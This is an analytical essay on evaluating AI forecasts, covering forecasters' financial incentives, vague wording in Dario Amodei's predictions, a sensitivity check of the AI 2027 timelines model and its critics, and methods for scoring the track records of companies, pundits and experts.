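Consultancies deserve a higher mark for strength of incentive than their sober tone suggests. They are paid when the client acts, and a client who reorganised for a change that came five years late will rarely ask for the money back. A newspaper has no stake in any particular date, but it gains from extreme forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic, so its interest shows in which forecasts it prints.

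Fear is the easiest incentive to get backwards. A safety campaigner who expects a catastrophe within ten years presumably hopes to be wrong, though people often suspect campaigners of wanting their forecasts to come true. That hope pushes towards a later and safer forecast while donations push the other way, so a reader who counts only the donations will discount the forecast too much. Many professional sceptics fear what AI would do to their own trades, and for them fear and book sales both favour saying that it won't work.

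### Salaries at MIRI and equity at Mechanize

An argument in January 2026 shows how hard it is to compare the strength of two people's interests. It began with an essay by the three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on making AI more capable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title calls for. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that warns of human extinction from AI. When another writer reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about AI, commenters began to discuss money.

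One reader objected that people who stand to gain enormous sums shouldn't be listened to much. Another replied that this applied to both sides. By his account, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the donations that fund those salaries would probably stop if the two men decided the danger was small. He thought they would also struggle to use their experience elsewhere, while Mechanize's founders could easily switch to safety work. Others answered that a Mechanize founder could become a billionaire, that a safety researcher at OpenAI might earn more than Yudkowsky counting shares, and that Soares could go back to software engineering.

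Which motive is stronger depends on more than the raw sums. One commenter suggested measuring the effect on welfare, which economists often treat as growing with the logarithm of what a person can spend. On that scale, a guaranteed doubling of income is worth ln 2, or 0.69. A 1% chance of a hundredfold increase is worth 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046, about a fifteenth as much. Equity with better odds can match the guaranteed doubling. For someone with a million dollars, a 10% chance of a billion is worth 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69.

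A forecaster's incentive to publish an opinion depends on how much publishing it changes what they stand to gain or lose. If an essay raised the company's chance of success from 10% to 10.1%, its author would gain only about 0.007, while the head of a charity who announced that the danger was over might lose a whole salary. By this measure, a modest salary can influence what someone says in public more than a fortune in shares. The shares could still strongly influence what a founder comes to believe privately, since doubts about the work would make every day of it unpleasant.

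Some forecasters offered evidence about their own motives. Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, meant partly to leave him free to change his mind. He added that he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s. One of the Mechanize founders pointed to hundreds of sceptical comments he had made from 2023 onwards, before he planned to start an AI company. He thought people's social circles influence their views far more than money does. A reader replied that this cleared him of deceit but not of self-deception, because people will give up a good deal to keep a consistent picture of themselves.

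That reply applies equally to Yudkowsky, whose warnings go back more than twenty years. On the sheet of paper, both men would get a high mark for past commitments, perhaps higher than for money. Since each side's interests fit its own view, a reader can't use them to tell which side is right about extinction. A reader who discounts only one side has decided who is right before looking at the arguments.

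### Interests that fit either forecast

In that dispute, it was at least clear which belief benefited each side. Mechanize gains if people think AI is safe, and MIRI gains if they think it is dangerous. For the largest AI companies, the entry should often be "can't tell."

In November 2026 two of them asked for limits on their own industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On the same day Amodei called for a "speed limit". Anthropic was also delaying the first stage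 of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Many commentators pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Amodei had made a similar appeal in September, and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and its talk of the "frontier" a moat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, on the promise of a $30 trillion market, while it asked everyone to slow down. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes.

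If the companies had said that AI was safe and needed no limits, the same critics could have explained that just as easily, since reassurance keeps regulators away and customers calm. A company in the lead might want limits to keep rivals behind it, and a company that has fallen behind might want limits to give it time to catch up. A profit motive can therefore explain either a warning or a reassurance, whether the company is ahead or behind.

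A critic who responds to a company's warning with "of course they would say that" is in effect giving a profit-seeking company a 90% chance of issuing a warning. If the company had issued a reassurance instead, the same critic would have given 90% to that. These estimates are inconsistent, because the company can't do both and so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If he had to commit beforehand, he might give each 50%. If he also gives an honest company a 50% chance of warning, because he hasn't yet studied the danger, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning shouldn't change how much he suspects the company.

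The reader should disregard any interest that could explain either forecast. It may still have influenced the forecaster, but the reader can't detect that from the direction of the forecast. An interest is useful only if it makes some forecasts more likely than others. Suppose a profit-seeking company has a 90% chance of predicting early, impressive capabilities, and a disinterested observer has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so such a forecast is evidence of self-interest.

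Vague motives can sometimes pass the test if critics make them more specific. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collects three that people have attributed to the companies: advertising the product's power, distracting from harms such as plagiarism, and "regulatory capture", in which a firm shapes the rules to shut out smaller rivals. Capture at least predicts that the rules will cost rivals more than they cost the firm proposing them. Karpf looks at this kind of detail in his newsletter. He objects to Amodei's comparison of outside monitors with bank examiners because bank examiners have the threat of government penalties behind them. Rules without penalties would suit a company that wanted to look responsible at little cost.

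Alexander rejects all three motives. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei, for instance, dates his work on AI risk to 2016, well before Anthropic existed. Shares he did not yet own can't have caused his original worry. They might still affect how he acts on it, and ten years of public warnings have committed him to a view that would be awkward to drop.

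For the November calls, then, profit can be ruled out as an explanation of the warnings about danger, unless the details of the proposed rules suggest otherwise. Profit could still explain the same leaders' forecasts of how soon AI will transform business, because investment, recruitment and sales all give them reasons to predict earlier dates, and few of their interests favor later ones.

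## Pinning down the claim and reading the argument

After writing down the interests, the reader can turn to the forecast, which usually needs rewriting before anyone can check it. A complete forecast needs an event, a threshold, a date, a probability and a resolution source, which is the statistic, document or person that will settle whether the forecast came true.

Some forecasters supply nearly all of these. In 2025 Guive Assadi gave a less than 30% chance that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. The government publishes the rate every month, so nobody should need to argue about the result. His forecast is in a list by jessicata, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong who collects AI predictions every year and grades the ones that have come due. Many of the other forecasts in the list look more like two that Amodei made in early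 2025.

### "Smarter than almost all humans"

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

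The window closes on 31 December 2027, but the threshold is much looser than it sounds. Most people know little law or chemistry, so an AI could beat almost all humans at both while being worse than every working lawyer and chemist. Chatbots were arguably close to that standard when he wrote. The claim is far stronger if he meant that AI would beat the specialists in each field.

"Almost all things" could include physical work, but probably doesn't. Windows Central reports that in Davos the same month, Amodei predicted AI would first beat almost all humans at almost everything, and later all humans at everything, "even robotics". In March he described systems that could do any remote work but would face limits in the physical world, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

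"Most likely" can mean that the chance is above 50%, or only that no other two-year period is more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives 35% to 2026–27, 25% to 2028–29, 15% to 2030–31 and 25% to later or never. The most likely period is 2026–27, but the forecaster thinks there is a 65% chance that the event falls outside it. If 2027 ends without such a system, this forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.12 for the 35%, while one who meant 70% by "most likely" gets 0.49. Amodei's other remarks fit the weaker meaning better. In Davos he said he didn't know whether it would be 2027, and in March he was 70% or 80% confident of two to four years, which runs to 2029.

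Amodei named no resolution source, so the reader has to choose between the readings. It is fair to hold an author to the reading his conclusion depends on. Amodei wanted export controls because he feared that such AI might give China a commanding military lead. An AI that knows more chemistry than the average adult would not give China that lead, so his argument depends on the specialist reading. It also depends on the early date, because with enough time China might make its own chips.

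Rewritten on that basis, the forecast gives a 35% to 70% probability that by the end of 2027 at least one company will have a system that does remote work as well as leading specialists in most fields. The judges would be specialists who don't know which work is the AI's. Only the date came directly from Amodei. It helps to mark which parts the reader supplied, since a failure on one of those counts less against the author.

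### "90 percent of the code"

In an answer about jobs in March, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That put the deadline for the 90% at September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant. His phrase "what we are finding" suggests Anthropic's, but "the world" suggests everybody's.

| Whose code AI writes 90% of | Who could settle it | Result by September 2025 |
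|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, by number of lines | Nobody counts them | Unknown |
| Large technology companies' | The companies | Probably false |
| Anthropic's | Anthropic | Reportedly false |
| All economically useful code | Nobody, without a measure of usefulness | Probably false |

jessicata graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense", and then had to defend a choice of sense in the comments. Counting every line in the world would be pointless, because one short script can generate millions of them. A commenter thought Amodei had probably meant useful code, given that he was talking about jobs. Another linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for Anthropic's own lines.

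In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). If Amodei's "I think we'll be there" meant 80%, his forecast scores 0.64 with the September deadline. Allowing four more months and counting only Anthropic's code changes the score to 0.04. Amodei's admirers and critics could therefore honestly quote different scores for the same forecast.

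The rule about conclusions favours the industry-wide reading, since Amodei was discussing everyone's jobs. But he also said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, design the software and judge whether it was secure. If typing code takes 30% of a programmer's working time, an AI that writes 90% of the code frees only 27% of it. Fortune (2025) wrote that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs", and left out Amodei's "may" in a photo caption about AI writing all code within a year. Readers who see a forecast in the press should find the original before they judge its author.

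By January 2026, Amodei was saying that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering. That is a harder threshold than writing code, so a reader who treats it as a restatement of the March forecast will misjudge both forecasts.

### Elastic words

Some words make a forecast almost impossible to refute. No outcome can refute the claim that AI "could" replace most office workers by 2030. A forecaster who expects AI to be "in some sense" smarter than people can choose the sense afterwards. Conditions can also make a forecast hard to refute. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if the exponential trend continues, so if the trend slowed, the forecast would no longer apply, rather than being refuted.

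"AGI" varies the most in meaning. In the predictions that jessicata collected from 2024 and 2025, it variously means an AI that can do all jobs, one that could cheaply replace people in most jobs when weighted by power, or one that proves theorems as well as the programmer making the prediction. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, predicted that a company would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" arguably fulfilled that in September 2026. Roose also predicted that humans would lose their monopoly on human-level intelligence, which no company's announcement can settle. Even with a fixed definition, the way a survey frames its question can move the average date by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

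Sceptics use vague language too. When someone asked about the AI bubble bursting in 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet replied that what cannot go on forever eventually stops, which can't be wrong but gives no date. Marcus predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", which leaves him to decide how little counts. But he also made an exact forecast, that no single AI system would solve more than four tasks on a published list by the end of 2025, and jessicata graded it correct.

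Definitions can also shift between forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, first forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder" that matches a leading company's best engineer and is much faster and cheaper. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead forecasts an "Automated Coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group published both definitions, so readers can see that the two dates are for different events. The change would be suspicious if the group had kept the old name.

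Forecasts are often vague for reasons unrelated to wishful thinking. Amodei's March forecast was a spoken answer before a live audience, and few people define their terms in conversation. In his January essay, he was exact about training costs and chip numbers but vague about intelligence, which has no agreed unit. A forecaster with no stake might have written the same way. If wishful forecasters leave the threshold undefined 80% of the time and disinterested ones 70%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14, so an undefined threshold is weak evidence of wishful thinking.

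Vagueness is better evidence of motivated belief when it is one-sided. A forecaster might give exact figures for the benefits of AI and only "some disruption" for the harms, or raise money on the strictest reading of a forecast and later claim success on the loosest. The reader can also look at how a forecaster responds when someone asks for the terms of a bet. Two people on X, for instance, made a $1,000 bet on whether the mathematician Daniel Litt will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. "Interesting" is as vague as "smarter", but the bet can be settled because it names a judge.

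### Changing one input at a time

Once the claim is clear, the reader can check the reasoning, starting with whether reasonable changes to each input would change the conclusion. The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 is good for practice because its code is public.

The simpler version of the model extends a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The model starts in 2025 at 15 minutes and assumes that the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months. In roughly 45% of the simulations, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. The time needed for n doublings is then

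months = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. That is about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes, so the formula gives 37 months. The table changes one input at a time and leaves out two parts of the model (AI's contribution to research and the time needed to make the coder cheap), so its figures are not the model's published results.

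| Input changed | Months to a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Starting horizon of 7.5 minutes | 38 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
| Target of 1.5 working months | 29 |
| First doubling takes 6 months | 49 |
| Each doubling is 7% shorter than the last | 45 |
| Each doubling is 15% shorter than the last | 28 |
| All doublings take 4.5 months | 73 |

Most of these alternatives come from the modellers. Lifland's co-author Nikola Jurkovic set the target at 1.5 months, the group later favoured a first doubling of 5.5 to 6 months, and the caption of its publicity graph gave 15%. The starting horizon hardly affects the waiting time, but assuming that doublings keep getting shorter halves it.

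In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, criticized that assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal found that the modellers had fixed the 10% without giving a reason or a range of uncertainty. With each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the total time for all the doublings approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival year for superhuman coders was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Another forecaster, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had already tried the code and set the chance of shortening doublings to about zero because it looked suspicious.

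The AI Futures Project replied to the point about nanoseconds in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It said that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings follow the same 10% rule all the way up from 15 nanoseconds, an AI would need about 160 years just to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer, and it shows that changing one input without adjusting related ones can make a sensible model look absurd.

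The reply gives less support for the 10% figure. The modellers concede they are still highly uncertain about the shape of the curve. When Lifland later estimated how much easier long tasks become, without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he got 7% for the step from hours to weeks and 30% for the step from weeks to years.

They give two arguments for shortening doublings in general. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and growth has to be faster than exponential to get there in finite time. Second, long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so each further doubling should come more easily. The modellers now say they should have given the idea more than 45% weight. However, the first argument concerns where the curve ends up, while a forecast about 2027 depends on when growth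 starts to speed up. They accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3% to 30%. The modellers traced this to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up research by a factor of 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

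A 30% chance supports the group's stated claim that 2027 is plausible, but not the conclusion some readers may have drawn, that 2027 is more likely than not. Other curves widen the range further. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that could each be said to fit them. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in under a year, in ten years or never. Lifland and his colleagues say they like that part of the critique.

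Nobody can do the same with Amodei's forecast for 2026–27. He explains why larger training runs make better models but gives no calculation for the date, so there is no input to change. Forecasters who publish their calculations give critics more to find fault with, so a reader who trusts forecasters less for every flaw found will end up trusting those who showed the least work.

### Contrary evidence and double standards

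An author who wants a conclusion may mention the evidence against it, but in a weak form. A good test is whether an opponent would recognise the objection as their own. In March 2025 Amodei described earlier doubts about AI progress as "unprincipled objections". He allowed that the technology might stall and that people might spend ten years laughing at him, but he gave no reason why progress would stall.

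The *AI 2027* modellers argued that growth was speeding up because the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with every 7 months since 2019. They suggested that training AI to act as an agent might explain the change, and referred readers to METR's discussion. As titotal points out, METR also warned there that such training might be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. The modellers left that warning out. But the graph at the top of their forecast prominently included contrary evidence, a forecast by another group, FutureSearch, with a median of 2032.

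A reader can check for double standards by imagining the same finding pointing the other way. If the last few data points had shown a slowdown, would the author have dropped the longer trend in favour of them? The project's publicity graph left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on the grounds that their horizons were too short to be meaningful. GPT-3's horizon was two seconds, but the graph kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds. The group put the missing points back in a later version, and has since made the fair point that METR measured the early models with different tests. Still, the original cut-off made the curve fit better.

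The modellers were more even-handed about fit to past data. They didn't want a poor fit to count heavily against their favoured curve, and they made the same allowance for curves in which progress slows down.

Critics need the same scrutiny. titotal withdrew an accusation based on a misreading of the project's write-up, and linked to the modellers' reply at the top of the critique. But the review *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that the critic demanded too close a match with past data in several places. titotal also declined to offer another model and published no date that could be checked against events. The critique expresses confidence that AI could not rapidly improve itself through software alone, but doesn't argue for it.

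Some arguments in a forecast have no effect on the number. The group's more elaborate method began with RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. In the write-up, a curve fitted to past scores showed AI matching the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used dates the forecasters chose themselves, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025. Lifland said the curve had "informed" their choices. Deleting the curve would leave the forecast unchanged, so the curve can't be what supports it.

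### What would change the author's mind

An author who follows the evidence should be able to name some evidence that would change the forecast. The *AI 2027* modellers partly did this. Their simulations predict AI's time horizon at each date before a superhuman coder arrives, so new measurements can count for or against them. But the modellers then compared new results with the publicity graph, whose curve did not come from the model, so the comparison did not test the model. Kokotajlo was using that curve when he wrote that new data seemed consistent with the faster trend. The modellers have apologised, and say the real model would have made the data look like stronger evidence for early dates, so the mistake did not favour them.

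Amodei gave no such marker in his January essay or his March interview. His argument depends on models improving steadily with scale, so one obvious marker would be a model that cost ten times as much as its predecessor and was hardly better.

The question can also reveal how an author reached a conclusion. Under titotal's post, one commenter suspected that the modellers had tuned their inputs to support what they already felt. Lifland answered that he had tried not to, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning that the forecast relied on intuition, because readers might then think it useless. He wondered whether his reluctance was "motivated reasoning toward the choice I made before". The project later added the warning.

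Few forecasters make that kind of admission, and it would be unreasonable to count it against him more heavily than silence counts against others. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Lifland also records moving his median for AGI to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. If the model had served only to justify a fixed belief, correcting it should not have changed his date.

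### What studies of wording have found

Researchers have looked for signs of good forecasting in how people reason and write. The best-known work is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. The hedgehogs were less accurate, and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own subjects. Simple statistical extrapolation beat both groups.

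*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied written explanations from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and reports by stock analysts. It measured features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion, and found that a computer model could predict forecasting skill from the language alone.

Karvetski and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, compared people ranging from online crowd workers to superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed opposing views, tried to reconcile them, and compared the question with similar past cases. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like those of superforecasters.

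All three studies tested whether these cues predict accuracy, and none tested whether the forecaster wanted a particular answer. A careless novice with no stake and a clever investor with a large one can both be inaccurate. Amodei looks like a hedgehog in the March interview, where he derives almost everything from the idea that AI improves with scale. That is some reason to doubt his long-range dates but hardly a reason to think he wished for them, because he has held the idea since before Anthropic existed and it had served him well. The studies also dealt mostly with questions that resolved within months or a few years, so their cues may work less well on essays about AGI.

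Someone with a motive can also produce the approved style without meaning to deceive. In Kunda's account, people who want a conclusion try to build an argument that would persuade a neutral observer, and a neutral observer likes to see objections answered and past cases cited. But authors can choose past cases that suit their hopes. An author who hopes for slow change can compare AI with electricity, which took decades to reach most factories, while one who hopes for fast change can compare it with the smartphone, and both would earn credit for using a comparison.

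## Scoring the past record of companies, media and experts

A fairly compiled record of past forecasts measures a forecaster's accuracy, while style only hints at it. People's memories of past forecasts are rarely fair, because critics remember spectacular misses and forecasters keep quoting their successes.

### Building a fair record

A fair record starts from every dated forecast that someone made over a fixed period, in interviews, essays, earnings calls and social media posts. Suppose a chief executive made 40 in five years and 24 came true. A critic could accurately quote her six worst misses, and an admirer her six best hits, without revealing that she was right 60% of the time. If 40 is too many to check, a random sample will do, but a selection of famous forecasts won't. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed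 five well-known claims, including the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Case studies like these can show how a prediction went wrong, but they can't show how often predictions go wrong.

The grader should write the grading rule before looking up the outcomes. It should cover how late an event may come, who does the grading, and what happens to a forecast whose condition was never met. It should also keep one idea from counting many times. Someone who expects computer chips to keep improving could predict faster laptops, faster phones and faster supercomputers, and get three hits for one insight.

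Some forecasts are partly right, such as when the predicted event happens but at half the predicted size. Giving these half a point is reasonable, but the record should also include the number of forecasts that were fully right, since a generous grader can count many misses as partly right.

A hit rate means little until the reader knows how hard the forecasts were. The usual remedy is a baseline, a simple rule that anybody could have followed, such as "nothing will change" or "events like this happen 20% of the time". A skill score then compares the forecaster with the rule:

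skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score ÷ baseline's average Brier score)

A score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means she did worse. Suppose the executive gave 70% to each of 20 events and ten of them happened. Her average Brier score is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so against that baseline her skill is −0.16. But suppose events of this sort happen only 20% of the time. Someone who said 20% each time would have averaged 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, and against that baseline her skill is +0.15. Since the choice of baseline can determine whether she looks good or bad, the rule should specify it too.

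### Company promises

Companies that use AI have made many promises with deadlines about self-driving cars. In September 2016, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer wrote that driverless cars would carry most of Lyft's passengers within five years. Lyft stopped developing them in 2021, a year after its rival Uber. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay that mentions both exits, includes a graded table of predictions about when driverless cars would arrive. The grades assume that some of these predictions meant cars in widespread use or on sale, even where the forecaster didn't specify that. The essay's notes concede that some would be true if test drives and pilot taxi services counted.

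Other writers agree that the predicted dates kept slipping. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), a paper by self-driving researchers, mentions many unrealised predictions that driverless cars everywhere were "only 5 years away". *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calls some industry forecasts "disproven year after year". But both papers mention the missed forecasts while making other arguments, and the 2023 essay is meant to show that AGI is far off. None of them gives the share of all industry forecasts that failed.

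The 2023 essay also points out that nobody was better placed to predict success than the companies and their investors, who had spent about $100 billion in a decade. They also had the most to gain from sounding confident. Honest error, motivated belief and strategic statements explain their wrong predictions about equally well.

Rodney Brooks, a sceptical roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, keeps one of the more careful records in this field. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050. He never edits the original wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic. He also lists what he failed to foresee, such as the growth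 in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made the predictions and 582 times eight years later.

Brooks grades himself, and the form of many of his predictions helps him. He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, such as 2036 for flying cars that any rich American can buy. That prediction fails only if the cars arrive before 2036, so it is right even if they never arrive. Sceptics who make only this kind of prediction can build up excellent records without predicting when anything will happen. Brooks also predicted that some things would happen "by" a given year, and those predictions can fail if progress is slow.

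He had to add a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but rely on human help that the companies don't disclose. He recalls that "self driving" first meant a car, perhaps a family's own, with no driver on board or at a remote desk, whereas now it means a taxi service. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, taxis from Waymo, Google's driverless car company, blocked junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and that these requests had piled up. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2025" might therefore be scored as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, depending on which meaning the grader wrote into the rule.

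For AI software, jessicata's list includes eleven graded predictions about 2025, not all from companies. Eight were wrong because they expected too much. One writer expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best model at the end of the year scored about 37%. One prediction was partly right, and Marcus's cautious one was correct. The last, jessicata's own, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle. jessicata warns that this is a convenience sample and that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive.

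Consultancies and market-research firms publish many widely quoted figures on AI's economic effects, but public checks of the figures' accuracy are hard to find. The nearest equivalent may be the annual validation studies of TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite a report that these studies found an average error of +3 or −1 years for forecasts ten years ahead. They note that the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30% adoption.

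### Pundits and the press

In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College graded the forecasts of American political pundits. They drew names at random from a list of 56 columnists, politicians and officials who appeared often in print or on three Sunday television programmes, and ended up with 26 people. For September 2007 to December 2008, they read a random sample of each columnist's work and nearly all the television appearances. They used a dictionary of predictive words to rate each forecast from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will absolutely happen"), and two people independently coded each pundit's forecasts.

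A pundit gained a point for each forecast that leaned toward the correct outcome, lost a point for each that leaned toward the wrong one, and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided the total by the number of forecasts and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, the economist and *New York Times* columnist, got 15 right and one wrong and hedged on one, so he scored (15 − 1) ÷ 17 × 10 = 8.2. The columnist Cal Thomas got one right and 14 wrong, so he scored −8.7.

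The paper reports that six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse and 16 did neither. The college's press release, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, covers the 472 forecasts and gives nine as better, two as worse and 14 as neither. The treatment of hedges may explain the difference. The paper's test compares the number of correct forecasts with all forecasts, so a hedge counts against a pundit as much as an error. The columnist George Will, with 18 right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged, did significantly worse than a coin flip although he was right more often than wrong. If hedges are excluded, Will and one other pundit no longer do significantly worse, which leaves two, as in the press release.

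Liberals scored higher than conservatives, and the students suggest that conservatives may think more like Tetlock's hedgehogs. A simpler explanation is that the Democrats won the 2008 elections, so people who always predicted Democratic victories were usually right. Only a similar study of a year when Republicans won could separate the two explanations.

The press doesn't seem to correct for any of this when it chooses whom to quote. According to Donaldson and colleagues' summary of Tetlock's twenty-year study, popularity made experts more confident but no more accurate. As a result, audiences hear from experts who sound more confident than their records justify.

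Magazines also make their own forecasts. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough" technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The magazine had said its choices would soon have a profound impact on the economy and on how people live and work, so Funk measured success by worldwide sales, mostly in 2015. He left out seven of the 40 as too vague, including "universal translation". Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion and 14 had less than $100 million.

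Funk also counted what the magazine had missed, which few graders do. Eight technologies that took off after 2003 and never made the list had sales above $10 billion by 2015, led by smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. His list of misses isn't a random sample, because he searched the business press for successes. But counting omissions is the only way to catch a magazine that gets a perfect hit rate by picking only safe winners.

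His grades also depend on the year he gave them. Natural language processing, which the magazine chose in 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in his table. That field led to ChatGPT, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at a rate of about $30 billion a year. The magazine was right about the technology, but the success it expected "soon" took more than twenty years.

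No comparable audit of the press's AI coverage seems to exist. Such an audit would need a random sample of newspaper articles with dated forecasts, and a list of the AI developments that those newspapers failed to predict.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

Two studies of long-range technology forecasts reached very different results. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with 38% or 39% of shorter-range ones. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead an average score of 0.76 out of 1.

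Most of the gap probably comes from the grading rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon, on either side of the predicted year. This allowed an error of six years for a 20-year forecast and less than four months for a one-year forecast. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, as a qualified system, a commercial product or an experimental one in use. A technology that arrived ten years early would still count.

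Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about ground warfare from five sources published around the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. They left out vague statements and rewrote conditional ones such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" as "it will be available", which penalized careful forecasters. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts and could give partial credit. The score rises to 0.81 if every forecast that was at least half right counts as correct, and to 0.89 if a forecast counts as correct whenever it pointed to a promising line of research that is still active. This last test is lenient, since forecasts of fusion power would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s.

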